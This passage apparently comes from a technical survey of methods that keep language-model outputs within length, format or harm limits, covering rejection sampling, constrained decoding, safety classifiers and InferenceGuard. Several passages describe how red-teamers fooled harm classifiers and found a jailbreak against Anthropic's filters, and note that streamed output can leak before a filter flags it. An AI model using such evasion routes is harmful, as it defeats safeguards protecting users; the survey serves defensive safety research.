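An average pass rate doesn't show how much prompts differ. Suppose 80% of prompts have a pass rate of 0.87 and the other 20% have a pass rate of 0.02. The average is again 0.70, but all eight draws now fail for 17% of requests, compared with 0.007% when every prompt has a pass rate of 0.70. The average number of draws until a pass rises from 1.4 to 10.9. For a given average, differences between prompts can only increase the failure rate, because the probability that all $N$ draws fail, $(1-Z)^N$, is a convex function of the pass rate $Z$.

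Peng and colleagues measured a pass rate of 76.74% for Llama3.2-3B after Safe RLHF, but a developer can't tell from that figure whether redrawing would help. The model might fail now and then on every prompt, in which case four draws would nearly always be enough, or it might always fail on nearly a quarter of the prompts, where redrawing wouldn't help.

If no acceptable response exists, as with the 20-word summary that has to name twelve people in full, the program never stops. A developer can't tell from failures alone whether a request is impossible or only difficult. After 100 failures in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the pass rate is below about 3%. The program therefore needs a maximum number of draws and a rule for what to do when it reaches that maximum. It could release the draw with the lowest cost, but that would break the limit. Returning a fixed message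 keeps the guarantee if the message meets the threshold. An apology is harmless, so it would meet a limit on harm, but no fixed message could meet a threshold that requires answering questions about an article.

### Training a model to pass more often

Kim and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to train a model until its own distribution is $g$. Such training would make every draw pass, which would help when rejection takes too much computation. Their theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, a standard but unproved assumption that means a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems but can't quickly find them.

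The proof considers a model that writes a logical formula followed by a guess at the true-or-false values that make the formula true. A program can check the guess quickly, so the constraint "the guess must be right" is easy to measure. The distribution $g$ then contains exactly the formulas that have a solution, each with a correct one. If an ordinary language model had this distribution, the product of the probabilities it assigns to a formula's tokens would be above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Computing that product would be a quick way to tell whether any formula has a solution, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

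The theorem shows that such constraints exist, but not that a limit on length or harm is one of them. For some constraints, such as requiring only that the text begin with certain words, the exact distribution is easy to reach. The theorem is also about reproducing the whole distribution, which is harder than avoiding violations, since a program can avoid them by always writing the same acceptable sentence.

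Rejecting complete texts that contain a banned word produces a different mix of texts than blocking the word during generation. Suppose a model begins half of its texts with opening A and half with opening B, and that a banned word follows A 90% of the time and never follows B. Rejection discards most texts that begin with A, so 9% of the accepted texts begin with A and 91% with B. If the program only blocks the banned word, half of the texts still begin with A, and they continue in ways the model would rarely have chosen. Kim and colleagues give the example of a text about the risks of mosquitoes that must not mention malaria.

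Their method, GUARD, combines training with rejection. It first trains a second model $q$, called the proposal, to approximate $g$, and then applies rejection sampling to the proposal's outputs. Every released text still passes the check. With $g_q$ for the distribution of the released texts and $Z_q$ for the proposal's pass rate, their second theorem states

$$D_{\text{KL}}(g\,\|\,q)=D_{\text{KL}}(g\,\|\,g_q)-\log Z_q .$$

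The term $D_{\text{KL}}(g\,\|\,g_q)$ measures the loss of fidelity, and $-\log Z_q$ measures how rarely samples from the proposal pass. Neither can be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on each, and training that reduces the left side lowers that bound.

GUARD trains the proposal by sampling texts from the proposal's current version, discarding those that violate the constraint, and raising the probability of the rest. It gives more weight to texts that the proposal produces too rarely compared with $g$. If almost all of the samples fail, few remain to train on, so Kim and colleagues first prompt the original model to respect the constraint and train the proposal on the outputs that pass.

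In one experiment, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, had to generate 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". The original model did so in 0.23% of its draws, and the trained proposal did so in 41.6%. GUARD's loss of fidelity was 0.633, which means that a typical text from $g$ was about half as likely under GUARD as under $g$. Its term for rare passes was $-\log 0.416\approx0.88$, so the two terms add up to about 1.51. The original model has no loss of fidelity, since rejection from it gives $g$ exactly, but its term for rare passes is $-\log 0.0023\approx6.07$.

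Training used 800,000 draws. It saves roughly 432 draws per released text, so the total saving matches the draws used in training after about 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for updating the model. That is a small number for a service with many users, but the proposal works for only one constraint.

Prompting alone also raised the pass rate, but it reduced fidelity more. Prompted texts put "amazing" near the beginning and resembled one another more. They scored 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, where lower means more diverse, compared with 0.040 for GUARD and 0.032 for $g$. Kim and colleagues also tried a crude program that makes "amazing" the last token if it hasn't already appeared. It never violates the constraint, but its divergence from $g$ was 6.06, nearly ten times GUARD's.

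In a further experiment, GPT-2 had to continue stories with unhappy openings so that the last sentence scored above a threshold of 0.98 on a classifier for joy. Training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%, and the stories were about as varied as those from $g$. The test covered only five openings, so it provides little evidence of how pass rates would vary across the prompts of a real service.

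A developer can increase fidelity by also rejecting some acceptable texts that the proposal produces too often, but this requires more draws. In a test with a deliberately poor proposal, halving a rough measure of the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws, and reducing it to a tenth took almost 10 times as many.

### Testing the prompt before answering

Rejection sampling accepts or rejects each response, whereas *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) proposes accepting or rejecting the prompt. An answer counts as a violation if an automatic verifier finds it invalid, for example because it contains invented facts. The method estimates how often the model's answers to the prompt are invalid, and lets the model answer only if that rate is within a risk budget $\varepsilon$.

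The program draws answers one at a time. After $n$ draws, it computes the share of violations so far, $\hat R_n$, and a margin of error

$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a wrong verdict. If $\hat R_n+r_n\le\varepsilon$, the prompt passes and the user receives the next answer the model draws. If $\hat R_n-r_n>\varepsilon$, the prompt fails and the system abstains. If neither condition holds, the program draws again, up to a maximum, and then abstains as well. An ordinary margin of error would produce too many wrong verdicts if a program checked it after every draw and stopped as soon as the result looked clear. The wider margin is meant to hold for all values of $n$ at once.

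Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is low, but a confidence cut-off can't enforce a risk budget by itself. Mohandas gives the example of a model that is wrong 10% of the time and whose confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Either all of its answers pass the cut-off or none do. If they pass, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the confidence may be perfectly calibrated.

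The guarantee is a chance constraint, and it is much weaker than that of rejection sampling because no verifier checks the answer that the user receives. With the 40% budget that Mohandas used in the experiments, a prompt can pass even if two in five answers to it are wrong. By the time a prompt passes, the program has drawn many answers that the verifier accepted, and it could release one of those instead. The test makes more sense for prompts that recur, because once a prompt passes, the model could answer it thousands of times without a verifier.

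A prompt that fails the test may still have good answers. If the model gets a question wrong half the time, the prompt exceeds a 40% limit on the error rate, but rejection sampling would need only two draws on average to find an answer that passes.

Mohandas tested the method on Llama-3.3-70B with at most 40 draws per prompt and $\delta=0.05$. All the easy factual questions and half of the medium ones passed. None of the hard questions passed, and these were underspecified or asked about future events. The released answers contained no violations. Mohandas says this follows by construction, but the construction only limits violations to 40%.

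The reported numbers of draws don't fit the formula. At these settings, a prompt needs at least 17 draws without a violation to pass and at least seven violations in a row to fail. But the easy questions took 9.3 draws on average and the hard ones took 6.1. The experiments can't have used the margin as printed, so they are weak evidence for the guarantee.

The margin is also too wide for small budgets. After forty draws without a violation, a developer can certify a rate of 26% at best, and certifying a budget of 1% would take about 32,300 draws. A developer who fixes the number of draws in advance needs 299 without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Allowing early stopping saves draws on hopeless prompts, but with this formula it greatly increases the number of draws needed to certify a small budget.

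### Classifier cut-offs as filters

For harm, the check is usually a classifier with a threshold on its score. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at very high reliability by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A small language model continued fan fiction by one sentence, which was not allowed to injure any character further. A classifier scored each proposed sentence, and the program rejected those that scored above the threshold.

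The researchers chose the lowest cut-off at which readers liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. For the final classifier, the program rejected any sentence with more than a 0.18% predicted chance of being injurious. On a test set of about 100,000 examples, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious examples (0.08%) and wrongly rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. When the program drew sentences until one passed, it rejected 50% to 60% of them, so it needed about two draws per accepted sentence. In comparisons with unfiltered sentences, readers preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

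In the test set, about one in 37,000 of the examples that passed was injurious. The classifier missed only two injurious examples, which is too few for a precise estimate, and the true miss rate could be as high as 0.3%. These rates apply only to ordinary stories. People who used a tool that suggested word changes took 26 minutes on average each time they fooled the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues had already trained this classifier on earlier attacks. Without that training, fooling it took 13 minutes.

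The cut-off could be this strict because a story can continue in many harmless ways. When a prompt leads almost only to harmful responses, redrawing gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If every response to a prompt were injurious and the classifier had a 0.08% chance of missing each one, it would almost certainly reject a single draw. Over 100 draws, the maximum in the quality tests, the probability of releasing an injurious response would be about 8%.

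A filter that simply refuses avoids this problem, but each wrongful rejection leaves the user without an answer, rather than just waiting for another draw. At Redwood's setting, a chatbot would refuse a quarter of all harmless requests. Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons therefore reject much less often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version on 5,000 conversations and found that it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

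*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that works in two stages. A probe, a simple linear classifier, reads the chatbot's internal activations while it writes. If the probe's score is above a cut-off, a separate language model trained as a classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines both scores to make the final decision. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. The whole system needs 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous filter.

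During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. The share of wrongful rejections is therefore at most 0.05%, and presumably lower, since some of the flagged queries were likely real attempts at misuse. The new design accounts for only part of the drop from 0.38%, because Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the older filter.

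The rate of missed violations is less certain. In a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded attacks, roughly 1.4% got a harmful answer past the probe alone, at a cut-off that refuses 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with the second classifier lowered that share. But the figure may be too low, because it counts an attack as stopped if the filter flags it at any point. If the chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the user may already have read harmful text by then.

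Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the full system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Most attempts were steps in a search for a method that works, and an attacker who has found one can use it again, so the result doesn't mean that the filter misses one harmful answer in 198,000. The company doesn't treat the problem as solved. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

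Filters outside the model can also compensate for gaps in its training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of an OpenAI model with the same weights but different safeguards. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported the gap, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

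## Decoding that tracks the remaining budget

Rejection sampling checks a response only when it is complete, so the model can write hundreds of tokens that the program then throws away. A program that can measure or predict the cost earlier can steer the model during generation and abandon a partial response before it exceeds the limit.

A cut-off enforces a length limit but may leave the text unfinished, and developers usually want complete output. Suppose a format requires a closing brace for every opening brace, and the limit is six tokens. After three opening braces, the model needs all three remaining tokens to close them. A fourth opening brace would be fine in a longer text, but here it would leave only two tokens to close four braces. The program therefore has to forbid every token after which no valid completion fits into the remaining length.

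### Masking tokens by remaining length

A program masks (forbids) a token by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others to add up to one. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, know of no widely used tool whose mask takes the remaining length into account. The usual tools mask a token only if no valid text of any length could follow it, so a model can keep opening braces until it reaches the length limit.

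Their own mask represents the format as a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state with each token it reads, and it accepts a text that ends in one of its accepting states. In the example, the state is the number of open braces, and only zero is accepting. Let $n$ be the maximum number of tokens, and let $\beta_t(s)$ be 1 if the automaton can get from state $s$ to an accepting state in the $n-t$ tokens that remain after step $t$. A backward pass computes these values before generation starts. At the last step, $\beta_n(s)$ is 1 only for accepting states, and for earlier steps

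$$\beta_{t-1}(s)=1\quad\text{if some token leads from } s \text{ to a state } s' \text{ with } \beta_t(s')=1 .$$

Padding fills the unused positions, so shorter texts also count. During generation, a forward pass tracks the automaton's current state, and the program allows a token at step $t$ only if it leads to a state with $\beta_t=1$.

If the starting state has a valid completion, every permitted token leads to another state that has one, so the model never reaches a dead end. Every output is then valid and within the limit, and the program discards none. This method also works for word limits, since counting up to 20 words takes only 21 states.

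Dang and colleagues tested the new mask on 1,000 tasks in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write calls to software functions in JSON, a standard data format, using at most 128 tokens. All of the outputs were valid with the new mask, compared with about 95% with the usual one. Each token took 1.86 milliseconds with the new mask, 1.83 with the usual one, and 1.69 without any mask.

### Why masking distorts the distribution

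A mask can guarantee valid outputs but produce them in the wrong proportions, as in the earlier example of the banned word. Dang and colleagues give a simple case. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and exactly one of them must be 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100, and rejection sampling would produce each a third of the time. With a mask, the first digit is still 1 half of the time, because both digits can lead to a valid text. After a 1, the mask forces the rest to be 00. The text 100 therefore appears half of the time and the other two a quarter each, even if the mask takes the remaining length into account.

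To get the right mix, the program has to weight each token by the probability that the model would go on to meet the constraint $\mathcal{C}$:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\mathcal{C})\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot\Pr[\mathcal{C}\mid x_{\le t}] .$$

Two of the four possible continuations are valid after a first digit of 0, and only one is valid after a first digit of 1. The weights for 0 and 1 are $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14$, so the first digit should be 1 a third of the time.

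For a language model, the second factor is a sum over too many continuations to compute exactly. Dang and colleagues estimate it with a hidden Markov model trained on two million samples from the language model. A hidden Markov model is a much simpler text generator that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token in each. Its next tokens depend only on its current hidden state, so a backward pass like the one above, run over pairs of hidden states and automaton states, can add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. The program then draws tokens from a weighted product of the two models' probabilities.

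Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the remaining error. The program writes several texts in parallel, called particles. After each token, it multiplies the particle's weight by the ratio of the probability the token should have had to the probability with which the program drew it. It then replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. In the three-digit example with a plain mask, the ratio is the total probability of the permitted digits. The text 100 has one free digit and two forced ones, so its weight is $1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The other two texts have only one forced digit, so their weight is $\tfrac12$. Frequency times weight is $\tfrac18$ for all three, as it should be. The correction is approximate for any finite number of particles and becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many.

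The better mix made the function calls slightly more accurate. With 16 particles, 71.6% of outputs called the right function with the right arguments, compared with 69.7% under the usual mask. Part of that gain must come from the outputs that the usual mask left invalid. On a second task, writing database queries, the hidden Markov model helped only with several particles.

| Particles | Usual mask | Mask by remaining length | With hidden Markov model |
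|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov model also makes generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on its size. Eight particles with the plain mask are more accurate than four with the hidden Markov model, and they also take less time if running time grows in proportion to the number of particles.

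All of this requires a constraint that an automaton can express. Even for database queries, the character-level automaton had about 8,000 states, and a version restricted to one next state per character needed 57,000. Nobody knows how to write an automaton for a harm score that comes from a neural network.

### Scoring unfinished text

An early way to look ahead without an automaton was to ask a language model how promising an unfinished text looks. Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, described the constraint $C$ in a sentence, such as a list of words that the text will contain. They then ranked candidates for the next token by

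$$\log p(y_{\le t}\mid x)+\lambda\,\frac{\log p(C\mid y_{\le t})}{|C|} ,$$

where $|C|$ is the length of the description. The second term is high if the text so far makes the description likely. If the text must mention snow, for example, "winter" can beat "summer" even when "summer" is the likelier next word.

With Falcon-40B-Instruct, the average share of required words that appeared in the sentences rose from 88.7% to 97.6%. In a toxicity test, the probability of toxic text from the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct fell from 21.5% to 12.5%. Generating a short sentence took 4.8 seconds instead of 1.0, and a long answer took 63 seconds instead of 10. The method has a fixed weight $\lambda$ and no threshold.

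Its weak point was judging unfinished text. Models were good at distinguishing complete sentences that contained the required words from those that didn't. But when two sentence beginnings differed only in their last word, many models picked the better one just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which is mainly about calibrating a multiplier for best-of-N, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that it matters how the scorer is trained. One of their baselines, ARGS, scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained only on complete ones. PARGS trains on unfinished responses but gives each the label of the complete response it came from, although a response that ends badly may have started well. CD-Q trains a network to predict the expected score of the finished response, and it worked best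 of the three. Choosing token by token is still a heuristic, because computing the exact probabilities would again require a sum over all continuations.

### A budget inside the state

InferenceGuard, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a predictor of this kind with a running count of the remaining budget and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A later version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

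Ji and colleagues extend the state, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, by a number $z_t$, the budget that is left. It starts at the limit $d$, and after a token with safety cost $c_t$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d .$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is plain subtraction. Dividing by a discount factor below 1 makes the remaining budget grow, because later costs count for less. The experiments use 0.999, so an untouched budget of 10 grows to 11.4 over 128 tokens.

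The constraint then moves into the objective. Ji and colleagues minimise a task cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and they change it to

$$\tilde c_{\text{task}}=\begin{cases}c_{\text{task}} & \text{if } z_t>0,\\ n & \text{if } z_t\le 0,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a very large number. A response that stays within its budget pays no penalty, however close it comes to the limit. No multiplier is necessary.

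Suppose the budget is 10, $\gamma=1$, and the model writes a response in three blocks of tokens. The first block costs 3, which leaves 7. The model can then continue in three ways.

| Continuation | Cost of second block | Budget left | Cost of third block | Budget left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

B is the best response within the budget. A penalty of 5 per unit of cost would select C, which scores $1-5\cdot4=-19$, while B scores −34 and A −46. Tracking the remaining budget avoids this, but A still has more budget left than B after the second block. A program that checks only the current balance could therefore choose A and run out in the third block, so it also needs to forecast the cost of later blocks.

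### The critic and the search

The forecast comes from a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the language models in the experiments. It takes the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget as input and has two outputs, or heads. One predicts whether any budget will be left at the end of the response, and the other predicts the final task cost. Because these predictions are separate, a developer can change the penalty $n$ without retraining the critic. To train it, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses from the language model to each training prompt and scored them.

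The program uses a form of beam search that samples 128 blocks of 32 tokens at each step. A block's score is its predicted task cost if the first head gives it a probability above 0.5 of finishing within the budget, and $n$ otherwise. The program keeps the best quarter of the blocks, extends them, and repeats this until the responses are complete. For complete responses, it uses the measured costs instead of the predictions.

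When no block looks safe, the program samples a new set. At each position, it bans the tokens that appeared there in the failed attempts, which forces the model to generate something different. It resamples for at most two rounds and then continues with the best blocks it has, even if all of them look unsafe.

If the cost model can score unfinished text, the program can also skip the critic and use the remaining budget measured after each block. Choosing one token at a time would not work as well. Ji and colleagues found that tracking the budget didn't help token-by-token methods, because the remaining budget doesn't affect the choice of tokens until it runs out, and by then it is too late to recover.

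### The almost-sure guarantee

The main theorem concerns the problem with an infinite penalty, $n=\infty$. Suppose safety costs are never negative and this problem has an optimal policy with finite expected cost. Then that policy keeps every response within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so has a lower expected task cost.

If the policy had any chance of exhausting the budget, its expected cost would be infinite, contradicting the assumption of finite cost. The proof therefore depends largely on this assumption, which amounts to saying that some policy can always stay within the budget.

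Another theorem shows that a policy using only the model's activations and the budget can be as good as one using the full text, if the activations contain all the relevant information.

A program has to use a finite penalty $n$. Suppose task costs are never negative, there is no discounting, and the best policy within the budget has an expected task cost of $V$. A policy that exceeds the budget with probability $p$ has an expected cost of at least $pn$, so it can be optimal only if $p\le V/n$, a bound that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For $V=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, up to 1% of an optimal policy's responses could exceed the budget.

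Non-negative costs matter because they prevent the remaining budget from increasing during a response. Ji and colleagues consider non-negativity a natural assumption for language models, but the average safety cost of most methods in their experiments is below zero, so their cost model does give negative scores. A response could then reach a cost of 12, add harmless text that scores −5, and finish at 7, within a limit of 10. This is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, but within a single response rather than between prompts.

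### Safety rates, rewards and running time

Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, the final model from Safe RLHF, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for testing safety. The budget was 10. They compared InferenceGuard with ordinary beam search and with best-of-N, which draws $N$ complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both baselines ran in two versions. The Lagrangian version subtracted 5 times the safety cost from the reward, and the budget version assigned a very large cost once the budget was exhausted, as InferenceGuard does. Best-of-N drew 200 responses, and the other methods sampled 128 blocks at a time.

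| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: within budget | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N, Lagrangian | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best-of-N, budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian | 50.19% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.35% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
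| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard kept the most responses within the budget on both models. For Alpaca, about one response in eleven still exceeded the budget, although according to the theorem the optimal policy never does.

One reason for this gap is that the search can only choose among blocks that the language model writes. The budget version of best-of-N should pick a response within the budget whenever its draws include one, but using Alpaca, it failed for 40% of prompts with 200 draws and for 34% with 500. If every prompt had Alpaca's average pass rate of 29%, even 50 draws would almost never all fail. So for about a third of the prompts, Alpaca hardly ever writes a response that meets the limit.

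The critic is another reason, because it was trained on responses that the language model wrote without guidance. It therefore predicts how a text would usually continue, while the theorem concerns the best possible continuation. On a prompt that Alpaca almost always answers harmfully, an accurate critic would reject nearly every first block, including those from which a careful search could still reach a safe answer. The program also continues even when both rounds of sampling fail. A guarantee for every output would still require a final check, as in rejection sampling.

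Replacing the Lagrangian score with the budget raised the reward in every case, by 1.7 to 2.4 points, and kept more responses within the limit. This change accounts for most of the safety improvement on Beaver, but it added only 6 to 9 percentage points on Alpaca. The largest gain on Alpaca, from 59% to 88%, came in going from beam search with a budget to InferenceGuard without the critic. These two methods seem to differ mainly in InferenceGuard's second round of sampling with different tokens, which the theorem doesn't cover. The running times fit this explanation. InferenceGuard took much longer than beam search on Alpaca, where the first round must often have failed, and equally long on Beaver. The extra safety on Alpaca also lowered the reward by 1.2 points. Adding the critic raised the safety rate by another 3 percentage points.

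The Lagrangian versions could have been stronger, because their weight of 5 was fixed in advance rather than tuned to the budget. But for best-of-N with 500 draws on Alpaca, doubling the weight raised the share of responses within the budget only from 52% to 54%. The penalty may also have applied to a different quantity from the budget. Alpaca alone has an average cost of 1.33, yet 70% of its responses exceed a total of 10, so the two figures probably measure different things.

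A high safety rate can also come from useless text. A version of ARGS that chose each token by safety cost alone kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within the budget, but its average reward was 0.01, and the sample responses are barely coherent. InferenceGuard, in contrast, raised the reward above the unguided level on both models. However, it took 33 to 65 times as long as the model alone to generate short responses on V100 GPUs, an older generation of hardware.

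The 100% for Beaver was measured on a finite set of prompts. If those were all 3,400 prompts in the dataset's test set, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.09% of responses to similar prompts exceed the budget. Ji and colleagues do not address prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, which they leave to future work.

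## Meeting thresholds with a frozen model by optimisation

InferenceGuard searches among texts that the language model has generated. Other methods also keep the model's weights fixed but solve a constrained optimisation problem at test time. They adjust the words of one text until its costs meet their thresholds, or calculate how to reweight the model's responses.

### Gradient descent on a single text

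Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, introduced a method called MuCoCO, which looks for the most probable text that meets every threshold:

$$\min_{y}\; -\log\pi(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(x,y)\le\tau_i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Gradient descent works in small steps, but words are discrete, so MuCoCO represents each position in the text by a probability distribution over the vocabulary. It starts with all words equally likely and adjusts the probabilities over 100 steps, keeping the weights of the language model and the scorers fixed. It then selects the most likely word at each position to form the text.

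Each constraint has a learned multiplier that responds to this text alone. Slack in one text therefore can't offset an excess in another, as it can when a multiplier controls the mean over many responses. To reduce oscillation, the program weights the gradient of each cost by

$$\lambda_i+(c_i-\tau_i) .$$

With a multiplier of 2, the weight on the cost is 2.5 when the cost is 0.5 over the limit and 1.5 when it is 0.5 under. The push towards a lower cost therefore weakens as soon as the text meets the threshold, before the multiplier falls. This amounts to adding a quadratic penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, descent can also converge on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve, which it cannot do with any fixed linear weight.

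In early tests, the text quickly met the thresholds but was disfluent. Gradient descent is good at finding inputs that exploit a classifier's errors. Kumar and colleagues therefore begin with thresholds so loose that any text meets them, and tighten them between steps 40 and 80. For formality, the limit on the negative log-probability of "formal" falls from 10 to 0.69, which raises the required probability from 0.005% to 50%. By the time the thresholds tighten, the text is fluent, and the optimiser only has to modify it to meet them.

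In a test of MuCoCO, a model had to rewrite 1,312 informal sentences formally. A separate classifier judged 78% of the outputs formal without constraints and 93% with a formality threshold. With only that threshold, the outputs drifted further from the original meaning. Adding limits on the distance in meaning brought them closer to the originals than the unconstrained outputs were, and the classifier judged 92% formal.

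Translation was harder. Kumar and colleagues tested 1,360 French sentences whose ordinary English translations were all informal. With the formality threshold, only 30% of the new translations were formal, and this fell to 23% when they also limited the change in meaning. With FUDGE, a method that adjusts each next-word probability with a classifier, 6% were formal. MuCoCO sets thresholds for every text, but if no candidate meets them all, the program still returns one.

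The method is also slow, partly because it has to fix the output length in advance and tries eleven lengths for each sentence. About 1,200 sentences took 90 minutes on one GPU, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE and 2 to 5 minutes for ordinary decoding.

### Adding noise to sample different texts

MuCoCO finds one text per input. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, add random noise to every step so that repeated runs end at different texts. Their method, MuCoLa, adjusts the embeddings of the tokens, which are the vectors that the language model uses as input. With $e$ for these vectors, $z$ for random noise, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nu$ for the noise level, one step is

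$$e\leftarrow\text{Proj}\Big(e-\eta\,\nabla_e\Big[-\log\pi+\sum_i\lambda_i(c_i-\tau_i)\Big]+\sqrt{2\eta\nu}\,z\Big).$$

"Proj" moves each vector to the nearest embedding of a real token, because the texts were mostly garbled without this step. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers per embedding but more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so embeddings take far less memory than distributions over the full vocabulary. MuCoLa could handle texts of up to 500 tokens, while a version that used these distributions ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens.

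Once a text is within all its limits, the multipliers fall towards zero and only the language model's own probability matters. This should keep the text closer to ordinary output than a penalty that always applies, and a toxicity test supports this. GPT-2 Large generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and MuCoLa limited the probability of toxicity to 0.01. An outside scorer rated at least one continuation as toxic for 52.0% of prompts when no constraints were used, 8.8% with MuCoLa, and 11.8% with DExperts, a strong competitor that steers each token with two extra language models. Perplexity rose from 25.5 without constraints to 29.9 with MuCoLa and 38.2 with DExperts.

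When the text had to contain given keywords, 99.7% of MuCoLa's outputs contained all of them, compared with 94.5% for *COLD Decoding*, a 2022 method that also samples with noise but gives its constraints fixed weights. People rated MuCoLa's texts a little less fluent than those of the best left-to-right method (2.29 versus 2.53 out of 3).

MuCoLa can't guarantee that its output meets the thresholds either. When Kumar and colleagues asked for a positive text containing a word that usually appears in negative ones, or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time. After several failed attempts, the program returns an ordinary sample from the language model, whether or not it meets the thresholds. Texts of 50 tokens often ended in repetition, and generation took 15 to 20 times as long as normal.

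### Gradient methods on newer models

Recent work still uses gradient descent on text, but mostly without thresholds. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning. The model writes a complete answer, and gradient steps then increase a weighted sum of the answer's reward and log-probability. The program changes the next token only if a new answer starting with the changed token earns a higher reward. Accuracy on a difficult benchmark rose by more than 20%, with 10% to 40% fewer model calls than strong baselines. The weight on the reward is fixed in advance, so this is a penalty method in the sense used earlier.

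*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) replaces continuous noise with a sampler that moves between actual tokens. It also cites earlier evidence that biasing ordinary left-to-right generation produces a satisfactory text faster than revising a whole text at once.

MuCoLa requires every scorer to use the language model's embeddings, so developers have to retrain existing classifiers for each new model. It also needs the model's gradients, which users can't get if they can reach the model only through an online service.

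Thresholds have had more success in diffusion language models, which, like the models DELTA uses for character limits, fill in a whole text over many passes. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) corrects the text's token probabilities after each pass. It looks for the closest probabilities, by KL divergence, whose most likely text meets every threshold. Like MuCoCO, it uses multipliers and a quadratic penalty, but it applies both only to the excess over the threshold.

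They report no violations in any of their tests, which included limits on toxicity. The method is guaranteed to converge only when the set of permitted texts is convex. A limit on a neural network's toxicity score doesn't generally define such a set, so the toxicity result is purely empirical. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) puts the extra computation at 5 to 20 times. Its own method avoids the inner optimisation by shifting the token scores with a formula, but it addresses constraints on expected values.

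### Calibrating one multiplier from samples

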